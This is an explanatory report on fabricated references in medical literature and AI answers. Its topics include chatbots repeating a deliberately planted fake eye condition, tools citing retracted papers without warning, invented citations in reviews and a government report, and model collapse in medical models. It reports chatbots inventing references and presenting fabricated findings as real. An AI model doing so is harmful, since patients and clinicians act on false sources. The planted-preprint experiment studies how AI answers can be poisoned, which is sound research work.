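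By April 2024 several chatbots were presenting bixonimania as real. Microsoft's Copilot described it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, but others were to questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

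A paper in *Cureus*, an online medical journal, also cited the invented research as genuine, and the journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. The preprint server has removed both preprints. Chatbots' answers about the condition still varied in March 2026, about two years after a chatbot first repeated the fabrication.

Nobody had used the word "bixonimania" for an eye condition before the experiment, so any chatbot that described it as one must have drawn, directly or indirectly, on the team's texts. An ordinary false claim is much harder to trace because it might have several origins. The chatbots most likely found the texts by searching the web, since they repeated the claim within a few weeks, which is probably too little time for a new text to get into a training corpus and then into a released model.

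The experiment can't show which of the four texts misled the AI tools. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that preprints carried so much weight, but the blog posts were online too, and she didn't test an invented condition that appeared only in blog posts. A search for "bixonimania" could return only the invented texts because nobody else used the word, whereas a false preprint about a common disease would appear among thousands of real papers. The most worrying answers are therefore those that brought up bixonimania when the question hadn't named it, but Smithsonian magazine does not report how often this happened.

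The bixonimania case is even weaker evidence about fabricated references, because the chatbots could read a full description of the condition, with symptoms and a cause. A fabricated reference contains only a title, some names and a journal. A model might repeat the title as a source, as ChatGPT did for Tay, or guess the findings from it. The *Cureus* citation is the closer parallel. Anyone who had opened the preprints would have seen the jokes, so whoever cited them must not have read them, just as people who copy a fabricated reference have not read the paper they cite.

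The experiment was ethically difficult because the team put false health information where patients could find it. The clues protected anyone who opened the papers, and an imaginary eyelid complaint is fairly harmless compared with an imaginary drug interaction. But chatbots repeated the claims about the disease without the jokes, so people who relied on them had no such protection. Removing the preprints did not fully undo this, and by then an article in a medical journal had also cited bixonimania. Anyone who repeats the experiment should probably set an end date in advance and ask the chatbot companies to correct the answers afterwards.

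The preprints' format may have made language models more likely to accept their claims. Omar and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and found that they accepted false medical claims more readily when the surrounding text looked clinical. A model that relies on such cues would accept a badly sourced claim more readily if it were formatted as a research paper than if it appeared in a casual post. Human readers have the same habit, but a doctor would have rejected the preprints on seeing their reference to the Starship Enterprise.

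### Tools that search only the research literature

Some AI tools search a fixed collection of papers instead of the open web. Their designers can make it almost impossible for the model to invent a reference. In one common method, which Tay explains, the software gives each paper it retrieves a label, and the model cites papers by these labels in its answer. An ordinary program, not the model, then checks that each label belongs to a retrieved paper and replaces it with the full reference.

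In 2026 Tay tested two AI search tools, Consensus and Undermind, by running 50 references from each through an automatic checker. It matched 93 with confidence, though 14 had small errors in the year or the journal. It flagged the other seven, but Tay checked them by hand and found that all were real works with faulty details, such as a missing DOI. None of the 100 references was fabricated, so the true fabrication rate could still be as high as 3%, but that is far below the rates for chatbots without search. Two 2024 comparisons that he cites reached the same conclusion about Elicit and SciSpace.

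The method only guarantees that the paper is in the collection. If Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex added a batch like the Zenodo records, the program would accept the labels as valid and print references to fabricated papers. The method also doesn't screen out real papers with false findings, which is what retracted papers usually are.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

Retracted papers are a useful test of how AI tools treat unreliable sources, because PubMed labels them and a tool needs only to look.

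Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted articles and the five most recently retracted ones. For each article, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article. They then asked whether the article had been retracted, and why. They asked each question twice and scored an answer as wrong if it used vague wording such as "controversial" instead of "retracted".

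| Tool | Articles with all five answers right (of 15) | Articles that appeared in a topic overview without a warning (of 15) | Answers whose score changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
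| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The last three tools are made for researchers, and they did worst. Their zeros may exaggerate the problem, since a tool built to summarise many papers may be bad at answering a direct question about the status of one. Overviews are a fairer comparison because they are what these tools are for. In overviews, the research tools presented a retracted article without a warning in 20 of 45 cases (44%), compared with 23 of 90 (26%) for the general chatbots. Tools that almost never invent a reference can therefore be more likely than a chatbot to offer a retracted one.

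Labenbacher and colleagues suspect the research tools rely on databases that are not updated often enough to include retractions, but they could not test this. They also could not tell whether a chatbot with a good score had detected the retraction or had not found the article. A later check with articles that were not retracted suggests the tools can find a given article up to 90% of the time, but it used newer versions of the tools. With only 15 articles, small differences between tools are not meaningful.

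Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, used a larger set from a narrower field, 93 retracted research articles on stem cells from PubMed. They turned each article's conclusion into a question, such as which study concluded that a certain treatment might help against a brain tumour, and put it to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3.

ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted article in 74 cases and mentioned the retraction in 46 of them. Grok 3 did so in 69 cases and mentioned the retraction in 32. A user would therefore have received retracted findings with no mention of the retraction in 28 answers from ChatGPT-4o (30% of all questions) and 37 from Grok 3 (40%). A typical user would see this less often, because each question practically described the retracted article.

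DeepSeek-v3 used only one retracted article, but 82 of its 93 answers named a study that did not exist. Yao and colleagues sometimes found the retracted article by searching for the invented title, so the model was probably recalling the right paper imprecisely. When tested on a comparison set of 20 articles that had not been retracted, it fabricated a reference every time. The questions encouraged fabrication by asking which study had reached a conclusion, which implied that such a study existed.

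None of the three models wrongly described any of the 20 sound articles as retracted. A chatbot's warning of a retraction is therefore probably worth taking seriously, but the lack of a warning is very little evidence that an article is sound.

Both tests used products from 2025, and the chatbot companies have since released much stronger models, which may look up an article's status more often. But the research tools' weakness seems to be in their databases, and a better model won't help if the record it receives doesn't mark the article as retracted.

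### What it costs the people who look

Librarians often have to establish that a cited work does not exist, and library software can even create the request to find it. Tay describes how each reference on a journal platform carries a link to a page in the reader's own library system. For a fabricated reference, the page shows what looks like a normal catalogue record and offers to order the article from another library. If the reader accepts, staff start searching for the nonexistent article.

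Confirming that a cited work does not exist takes many searches. Citation-only entries in Google Scholar make this harder because they look the same for invented articles as for real ones that exist only in print. Archives have even more difficulty because many of their holdings have no online description.

A psychologist and a hospital librarian both spent time on the ileostomy paper. Zhao and colleagues needed five graduate students and three undergraduates to manually check a sample of 100 unmatched references from each of their archives.

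There appears to be no count of the requests medical libraries receive for nonexistent works, so the total time spent on them can only be guessed. If one person spent ten minutes looking up each of the 8,140 fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PMC in August 2025, the searches would take about 1,360 hours, which is more than a month of full-time work for eight people. The true figure could be much lower, because readers never look up most references, or higher, because several people may each search for the same invented work.

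## Review articles, clinical guidelines and patient materials

Review articles are more likely than other papers to contain a fabricated reference. The Lancet audit found fabricated references in 16.7 of every 10,000 reviews, compared with 10.6 of every 10,000 other papers, a difference of 57%, according to CIDRAP.

Topaz described these figures to 林 as fabricated references per 10,000 papers, but they must count papers with at least one fabricated reference. Overall, the audit found 16.4 fabricated references and 11.4 affected papers per 10,000. For the figures to average 16.4, about 95% of the papers would have to be reviews, whereas an average of 11.4 requires only about one in eight, which is believable.

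He told 林 that the rate was higher because reviews have longer reference lists, in which a false entry is easier to miss, and because researchers most often turn to AI to summarise a large literature.

Longer reference lists alone could explain the whole difference. The audit checked about 39 references per paper. If reviews had 58 on average and other papers 37, an equal risk per reference would produce a 57% gap. Many reviews cite more than a hundred works, so review authors may even be more careful with each reference than other authors. Topaz's second reason could still be right, but only a comparison of rates per reference would show it. For a doctor choosing what to read, the rate per paper matters more, and it is higher for reviews.

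### What a false title can do in a systematic review

Systematic reviews that pool numbers have some protection against fabricated references because the review team needs each full article to copy out the study's numbers and combine them. The team starts by searching PubMed and other databases and screening the results. The PubMed search can't return a fabricated reference, but one can still get in when the team goes through the bibliographies of the studies it has found, a normal part of a thorough search. The reference usually drops out when someone tries to obtain the article and fails.

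A meta-analysis cannot pool a fabricated reference that consists only of a title and a list of names, because it has no effect or standard error. The pooled result is usually an average in which each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how uncertain its result is. For example, if one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, with a standard error of 1, and another finds 2 points, with a standard error of 2, their weights are 1 and 0.25. The pooled effect is then (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 1.25, or 4.4 points.

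An invented study can therefore distort a pooled result only if its numbers are invented too. A language model could do this if authors asked it to find the studies and fill in the data table. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an early test in which chatbots tried to replicate systematic reviews. The hallucination rate for references was 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. Those models are long out of date, and the rates don't cover invented results. Authors could also carry over an invented row by copying the data table of an earlier review instead of obtaining the original articles. Both routes are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin.

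Narrative reviews have no step that would expose a fabricated reference. One review may cite a source for the claim that single-session treatments reduce anxiety, and anyone writing a second review can copy the claim and the citation without looking up the source. The introduction and discussion of a systematic review have the same weakness, as does the explanatory text around a guideline's recommendations. A fabricated reference in a systematic review is therefore much less alarming in the introduction than in the table of included studies, where it would be treated as data.

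Systematic reviews take their data from the original studies and use earlier review articles mainly to find those studies. Topaz told 林 that errors pass from review articles to systematic reviews and then to guidelines, which is too simple an account of the first step. The higher rate of fabricated references in review articles should worry people who read those articles directly, including most doctors, more than people who read a well-conducted pooled analysis.

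Real references can also mislead in a narrative review. Jung and colleagues cite a test of manuscripts on healthcare simulation, a form of medical training, written by ChatGPT-4 and OpenAI's o1. About 60% of the references were accurate, but only 22% of the citations in the text were highly relevant to the sentence they followed. Someone who only looked up the titles would have missed many of the citations that were not highly relevant.

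### Whether fabricated references have reached guidelines

Topaz told ThePrint that some of the references from the urology paper with 18 false entries "are already being cited by other papers and appear in systematic reviews". In MedPage Today's *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026), he said that his team's further analysis was finding fabricated references in systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. Neither report gives a count or names a guideline. He used the future tense with CBS News, saying that such references "will end up in those guidelines".

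No published count appears to exist, and nobody seems to have identified a recommendation that was based on a fabricated reference. Topaz told 林 that he would make no claim about how much harm fabricated references have caused patients.

His statements mix two situations. A guideline can list an invented title among its own sources, or it can cite a real paper that has an invented title in its bibliography. He described the second situation to 林. His comment to MedPage Today, about a clinician who looks up a guideline's citations and finds that they "lead to nowhere", is closer to the first.

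Guidelines have almost certainly cited real papers that contain false references, since PMC alone has thousands of such papers. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* argues that this compromises the entire chain of evidence behind a treatment decision. The argument is fair when a guideline cites a narrative review for a claim that the review took from an invented study. It goes too far for a trial with one invented source in its introduction, because the patients and their results are still real. If most of a paper's references are false, however, readers have a reason to doubt everything else in it.

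Fabricated references in a guideline's own reference list would be more serious, and nobody has published how common they are. Jung and colleagues, who work on the digestive system and liver, suggest which references editors in their field should check first, including those behind surveillance intervals (how often a patient should return for a repeat examination), decisions about who should receive a transplant and when, and the choice of cancer treatment. A wrong source for any of these could change a patient's care.

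### What happened with retracted and paper mill papers

Researchers have counted citations to other kinds of unreliable source, such as retracted papers. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer compared the references of 20,553 guidelines with a list of 63,047 retractions. They found that 487 guidelines, or 2.4%, cited a publication that has since been retracted or was already retracted at the time. Of these, 179 cited a paper retracted within the previous five years, and 107 cited a paper retracted more than five years earlier.

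The team also read a random sample of 42 such citations. The guidelines cited only two of the papers critically, and none mentioned a retraction. Most used the papers as background or to support claims and recommendations. The team found no retraction notice for four of the 42, so about a tenth of the matches may be wrong.

This method would probably miss a fabricated reference. It checks a list of the publications each guideline cites for retractions, and an invented title would never get onto that list because it matches no publication. To find fabricated references, researchers would have to look up every entry in the raw text of each bibliography. With around 20,000 guidelines, that is a far smaller job than the audit of PMC.

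Systematic reviews also cite articles from paper mills. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) matched the references of reviews from 2013 to 2024 against Retraction Watch's data on retracted papers. Of 299 reviews, 17 cited three or more retracted paper mill articles, and one cited 13. The paper also reports that a US federal rule cited one of the worst affected reviews, which had cited at least five paper mill articles. The rule, issued in January 2023, added all types of uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attack. The citation alone does not show that the decision depended on those articles, and the rule may well have had enough other support.

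Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author who claims to belong to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. The network is a scheme for selling authorship, not a real group of scientists. Guidelines, patents and policy documents frequently cite its papers.

These cases show that guideline writers cite unsound work even when it carries a public warning. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, notes that people who write systematic reviews and guidelines do not always check for retractions, although reference managers such as EndNote and Zotero do so automatically. Of 68 systematic reviews that Prescrire describes as affected by a retracted trial, 19 came from Cochrane groups, which have a reputation for care. A fabricated reference would not trigger a retraction warning.

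Fabricated references are in one respect easier to catch than retracted trials. A panel member can study a retracted trial closely and find nothing wrong, but anyone who tries to open a fabricated reference discovers at once that something is missing. The number of fabricated references that get into guidelines therefore depends mostly on whether panels open the sources they cite as background, and the retracted papers cited in guidelines suggest that panels often do not look carefully.

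Chatbots can also give false references for a sound guideline. Bernstein and colleagues found fabricated references in ChatGPT-5's answers about orthopaedic guidelines, as well as a wrong PMID in 37% of all references and a wrong title in 31%. A doctor who used these answers to check a recommendation could easily conclude that a well-supported guideline was based on a study that did not exist.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

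The best documented case outside the journals is a US government report on children's health. The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published it on 22 May 2025. According to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*, the report had 522 footnotes and examined four possible causes of chronic disease in children: ultra-processed food, environmental chemicals, inactivity combined with chronic stress, and overmedicalisation.

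A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of the sources did not appear to exist. The two reporters from NOTUS, a nonprofit news outlet, had looked up the references and written to the people named in them. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as first author of a paper on adolescent mental health in *JAMA Pediatrics*, told them that she had done research on the subject but had not published that paper. The cited issue of the journal contained no such article, and the DOI link did not work.

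Seven sources out of 522 is 1.3%, about five times the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for references in PMC in August 2025. One document is weak evidence about government reports in general. The true number in this one may also be higher. BioSpace's *Fake Citations Plague RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report* notes that *The New York Times* found further erroneous references, but gives no number.

The MAHA report cited two of the invented sources to illustrate how drug advertising had led doctors to prescribe more ADHD medicines and antidepressants to children. It cited another, on steroids for asthma, to support the claim that overprescribing affects 25% to 40% of mild cases. When the reporters searched Google for that paper's exact title, the only result was the MAHA report.

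Harold Farber, a lung specialist and the supposed first author of the asthma paper, denied writing it. He had published similar research, but it covered one public insurance programme in Texas between 2011 and 2015. He said that citing that research instead would not have supported a claim about national practice.

The report already contained several errors in how it cited real papers. It cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy works at least as well as medication, but the review did not include therapy. It cited a sleep study on college students as one on children, and named the wrong journal. A journalist who checked only whether the papers existed would have missed these errors.

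The White House and the health department called the problems formatting errors. The administration removed the seven references, and a department spokesperson, Emily Hilliard, said that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". That could be true if the conclusions had other support, but any claim whose only source was an invented paper was left without support. It is also hard to tell, after the fact, whether a policy ever depended on a given reference.

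NOTUS did not establish who or what had written the false references. In PolitiFact's *MAHA report AI fake citations*, Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, discussed only what it would mean "if AI tools were used". The references do look like a language model's work, because they attribute plausible titles in suitable journals to real specialists. More than a year later, Kyrylenko (2026) described another such episode involving Kennedy in *RFK Jr.’s “Gold-standard Science” Runs Into Another AI Citation Scandal*, published in the conservative magazine *The New American*.

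Reporters found the false references in the MAHA report within a week because the report was politically contested, which gave them a reason to call the people it cited. Few review articles get that kind of attention.

### What patients see

Patients are more likely to see a fabricated reference in a chatbot's answer than in a journal. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) tested chatbots with questions a surgical patient might ask, for example about the signs of appendicitis, the risks of gallbladder removal and the alternatives to surgery for one type of colon cancer. On 20 August 2025 they put six questions to nine chatbots, once as written and once with "Please provide references" added. They examined all 1,249 references in the 108 answers, and three clinicians rated the quality of each source from 1 to 5.

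| Chatbot | Cited sources without being asked | References per answer when asked | Share hallucinated | Quality of sources when asked (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | No | 4.8 | 34% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek DeepThink | No | 4.7 | 25% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 4.2 | 10% | 4.4 |
| ChatGPT-5 | No | 12.3 | 1.9% | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-5 Think | Yes | 14.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Usually | 11.0 | 0% | 3.7 |
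| Grok 4 | Yes | 15.3 | 0% | 3.7 |
| Perplexity Research | Yes | 46.0 | 0% | 4.3 |
| Perplexity Search | Yes | 17.7 | 0% | 3.9 |

Sidhu and colleagues used "hallucinated" for irrelevant sources as well as nonexistent ones, so the share of fabricated references may be lower than these figures. The worst results also come from small samples. Grok 3 gave only about 29 references, so its 34% represents roughly ten. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

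All four chatbots that cited nothing until asked produced some hallucinated references, while the five that usually or always cited sources on their own produced none. Those five were probably searching the web and listing what they found, while the others were mostly writing references from memory. If so, patients careful enough to ask one of the four for its sources were the ones at risk of receiving invented references.

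Some of the false entries were hard to recognise, including articles with plausible titles and invented web addresses at institutions such as the Mayo Clinic. Grok 3's other sources were good, with an average rating of 4.3, so a patient who checked two or three real ones would have had good reason to trust the whole list. Nearly all of ChatGPT-5's sources were real, but more than half came from health portals, news sites and blogs, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers.

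Kang and colleagues compared the medical service OpenEvidence with four general chatbots as sources of information for parents of boys with hypospadias. They report that ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of its 33 references and the Chinese chatbot Zhipu Qingyan 4 of 17. The four general chatbots gave 129 references, of which the researchers could fully verify only 12. About two thirds of the 129 mentioned a guideline too vaguely for anyone to look it up, so parents can't use these references or show that they are false.

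Hallucination rates from different tests of patient information are not comparable, because each team defines a hallucinated reference differently. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* counts a reference as hallucinated only if the publication cannot be found, and puts wrong details in a separate category. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* also counts a real publication if the chatbot got two of its title, first author and year wrong. Under the scabies definition, many ordinary reference errors would count as hallucinations.

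All of these tests measured chatbot answers, not the leaflets hospitals hand out. A nurse who drafts a leaflet with a chatbot may delete the source list, check it, or leave it unchanged, and a colleague may review the text before printing. The share of leaflets with a fabricated reference could therefore be far below the rates in the table. To measure it, researchers would have to collect leaflets in use and look up their sources.

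Errors in print probably last longer than errors in chatbot answers, which can change quickly. Kumar (2026), a hospital doctor, writes that many chatbots began calling bixonimania, the invented eye condition, fictional immediately after *Nature* reported on it in April 2026. An incorrect leaflet can stay in a waiting room until somebody replaces it, and patients may keep copies at home for years.

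### Whether readers notice

Doctors may be poor at recognising invented research from the text alone. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, summarises a survey from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in which 20 emergency and trauma surgery physicians at four German hospitals each rated four abstracts. GPT-5 wrote the abstracts in its slower "Thinking" mode. Half made accurate claims, and the rest made deliberately false claims with a plausible explanation.

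The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts they saw (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (58%). This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.35, where 1 would mean that their willingness to act was unrelated to whether an abstract was accurate. Of the 54 abstracts they would have acted on, 57% were accurate, compared with 50% of the whole set.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.98 to 1.85, so the physicians may have had a modest ability to tell true abstracts from false ones, or none. Yesil writes that they accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones, which is a little harsh given the 20-percentage-point gap. Even so, doctors who would act on more than half of the false claims they see offer little protection against them.

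The ratings help explain the result. The physicians scored the true and false abstracts almost equally for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. Accuracy averaged 3.15 for the true abstracts and 2.88 for the false ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The physicians were more willing to act on abstracts they thought accurate, but their judgments of accuracy were unreliable.

The survey was small, and four ratings from one doctor are less informative than one rating from each of four doctors. It is also easier to say you would act on an abstract than to change a patient's treatment. The survey included no false abstracts written by people, so it can't show that AI makes false claims more convincing than a skilled human liar would. An earlier experiment, *Comparison of Medical Research Abstracts Written by Surgical Trainees and Senior Surgeons*, did compare chatbot and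 human writing. Expert surgeons graded ten abstracts without knowing who had written them, and gave the chatbot's work grades similar to those of the human authors. The chatbot was working from real research data in that experiment, but good writing is not evidence of sound research.

Neither experiment tested references. An abstract contains findings that a specialist might think implausible, whereas a reference contains only a title, some names and a journal, all of which a language model makes convincing. A doctor can expose a fabricated reference to a journal article in about a minute by searching PubMed, but doctors have no reason to check most references.

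In the known cases, the person who noticed nearly always had such a reason. Cabanac received an alert about a paper of his own. Keyes and Farber heard from reporters about work they had never done. The psychologist who questioned the ileostomy paper had wanted to read two of its sources. Jessica Waite, the librarian who checked the rest, told Retraction Watch that she could see how one or two false references might slip through. Most of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had one or two.

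## Whether training on contaminated literature makes later models less reliable

A fabricated reference that no reader notices stays in its paper, and companies may later train language models on that paper. Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations". Fabricated references very probably enter training data, but that does not establish that they make a model's medical answers worse. Most of the experiments cited as evidence of this effect tested something far more extreme.

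### How papers get into a training corpus

Some developers of medical models take their training text from the same archives that the auditors searched. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a way to choose texts for further training of an existing model, uses PMC articles and PubMed abstracts. To keep test questions out of this text, it first filters out the articles behind two sets of biomedical test questions, then any text that shares a run of 13 words with a test item. An ordinary paper with an invented reference would pass both filters.

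The makers of general chatbots rarely publish what their training data contains. But open-access papers are free to download in bulk, and Zhao and colleagues write that models frequently train on them. A developer could delete the reference lists before training, because PMC's files label each part of an article. But the model would then also see far fewer real references, and it might become worse at citing from memory.

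Models fabricate references even when the literature they train on is not contaminated. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Galactica, a 2022 science model trained on about 48 million papers, reference works and related texts, nearly all written before chatbots became common. Galactica still cited papers that did not exist, and its makers withdrew the public demonstration shortly after release. Any effect of contaminated training text would therefore add to a fault that models already have.

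### What a model could learn from an invented reference

Training adjusts a model slightly with every text, making it more likely to produce similar text. A model trained on an invented reference could learn to reproduce it, and could also learn a false link between a subject and a finding.

Models reproduce text word for word mainly when it appears often in their training data. GPT-4.1 could do this for computer science papers once they had about 1,000 citations. A typical fabricated reference probably appears in only one paper, and even the invented education paper that Tay traced had only 43 citations.

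The 26-model test by Topaz and colleagues provides some direct evidence on this question. The models rarely reproduced the fabricated references that had appeared in print. The titles they generated had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published ones on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the 0.90 that counted as a possible match. The identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. Some of the models came out before many of the affected papers and could not have trained on them, so the average might hide some copying by the newest models.

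A false link between a subject and a finding would be more harmful, but many invented titles do not state a finding. The title of the invented Schleider review includes the phrase "current status and future directions" but does not indicate whether the treatment works. The sentence that cites a reference is more likely to do damage. The MAHA report cited a nonexistent paper for the claim that doctors overprescribe in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases, and a model could learn that claim even without the reference.

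Models have always trained on literature in which some citations do not support the claims attached to them. Baethge and Jergas estimate that the source does not support the claim at all in roughly 8% of quotations. That is about thirty times the 0.27% of PMC references that Zhao and colleagues attribute to language models, though the ratio is rough because the two rates have different denominators. If false links between sources and claims ruined medical models, the older errors should have done so already.

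Invented names are a partial exception, because the same ones recur. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes invented researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. A later model's training data could contain such a name hundreds of times, attached to many subjects. But it would be hard to prove that the model had learned the name from papers, since earlier models already tended to produce these names, which is how they entered the literature.

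### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-documented error to pass from scientific papers into language models is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised the articles read straight across their two columns and joined "vegetative" on the left to "electron microscopy" on the right.

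The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" then turned up in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably for an unrelated reason. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

To find out whether models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them fragments of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it years later. The researchers compared what was known about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, as the most likely source.

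The last step of the loop, in which models pass the phrase into new papers, is an inference. The phrase became more common in the 2020s and had reached 22 papers by April 2025, which fits the idea that authors got it from AI tools. But Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, found it mostly in articles with authors from Iran, according to Retraction Watch (2025). The translation error could explain those cases without any AI.

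The timing also makes it harder to attribute the phrase to language models. A Russian chemist first reported it in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, after seeing it in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Authors could have used earlier AI tools, and Magazinov suspects that a model had picked up the phrase and that the same network of fraudsters then copied the machine-written text. The paper also matched a Telegram advertisement offering places on its author list. A paper mill would spread the phrase just as well by reusing its own text.

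Publishers disagreed about whether the phrase was an error. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, citing several concerns. Elsevier at first defended the wording in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

The case shows that a model can absorb an error from scientific text and that later models can keep it. It is weaker evidence about fabricated references, because the models learned one exact phrase that probably appeared on many web pages, whereas invented references differ from one another. Snoswell and colleagues point out that simple keyword filters work badly against the phrase because they would also remove every article that explains the mistake.

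### How rare findings disappear

Researchers who worry about recycled AI text usually refer to model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy as successive generations are trained on the output of earlier ones. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, credits the term to Shumailov and colleagues, who published their experiments in *Nature* in 2024.

Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 case reports, one of which mentions a rare drug reaction. If a model learns the corpus perfectly, each report it writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the reaction. If it writes 1,000 new reports, the chance that none mentions it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37.

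A second model trained only on the new reports therefore has a 37% chance of never encountering the reaction. If it does encounter the reaction, the third model runs the same kind of risk. The chance that the reaction has disappeared after four rounds is about 69%, and once it has, no later model can learn it from this text. A reaction in 10 of the 1,000 reports has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of disappearing in the first round.

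Real models add their own errors and tend to favour common over rare wording, so they can lose rare findings faster than this. Such losses are especially harmful in medicine, because doctors often need help most with unusual cases.

The rare reaction disappears in this example only because developers discard the original reports. If they keep those reports in the training set and add the synthetic ones, the reaction cannot disappear, although it becomes a smaller share of the data.

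### Medical models trained on their own output

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed medical version of this experiment in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a model on real clinical text and had it write a synthetic set of the same kind. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on that synthetic set and had it write the next set. Because each round started from a fresh copy, the decline comes from the text and not from repeated training of the same model.

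The researchers used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, for most of the text. One set of results comes from 790 hospital documents, including discharge summaries and progress notes. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts real notes. A value of 17 means its predictions are about as good as an even guess among 17 tokens.

| Text | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
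|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 17.5 |
| First synthetic set | 464 | 80.7 |
| Second synthetic set | 379 | 213.6 |
| Third synthetic set | 303 | 440.5 |
| Fourth synthetic set | 222 | 786.6 |

Two thirds of the medical terms disappeared, and perplexity rose 45-fold. In a much larger collection of 216,307 chest X-ray reports, the number of different words fell from 12,078 to about 200. By the fourth generation, the reports in the sample that He and colleagues examined no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures.

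They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much larger and more recent model, on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients. The vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, but most of the growth was irrelevant text, so vocabulary size alone would have wrongly suggested an improvement. Terms that distinguish the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, and those distinctions matter for choosing a treatment.

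He et al. studied R2GenGPT, a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. They used the same 9,781 real images in every generation but trained each new model on reports written by the previous one. The share of reports that declared "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, and the share of distinct reports fell from 96% to less than 1%.

The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20% throughout, so the decline came from leaving out real abnormalities. This limits the value of He and colleagues' experiment as evidence about fabricated references, which are inventions rather than omissions.

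The paper's figures for collapsed lungs also contradict each other. In one passage, detection falls from 82% to 30% over the generations. In another, the model labels 34% of images as showing a collapsed lung at first and 95% at the end, while also labeling 95% of images as normal. The general decline is hard to doubt because it appears in so many measures, but the individual percentages are less trustworthy.

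Two physicians also edited 100 discharge summaries from the four generations until they were fit for use. They rewrote 57% of the text in the first generation, so the model wrote poor summaries even when trained only on real ones. In the third and fourth generations, they rewrote nearly 88%.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, used material closer to the published literature. They tested two small Qwen2.5 language models on PubMedQA, a set of questions built from PubMed abstracts. Each generation trained on 5,000 answers written by the previous one, while the questions and abstracts stayed real. A control model went through the same number of training rounds with the original human answers.

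After three rounds of training on synthetic answers, the larger model's answers had grown from an average of 42 words to 60. The share of diseases and chemicals in them that also appeared in the source abstract fell by 24 percentage points. Repeated training alone cannot explain this decline, because the share rose by 9 points in the control model, which was trained with human answers.

Bhandari and Lingthep do not present these numbers as rates of clinical error. A disease missing from the abstract may still belong in a correct answer. They ran each version only twice, and the larger model had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has.

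### What happens when only part of the text is synthetic

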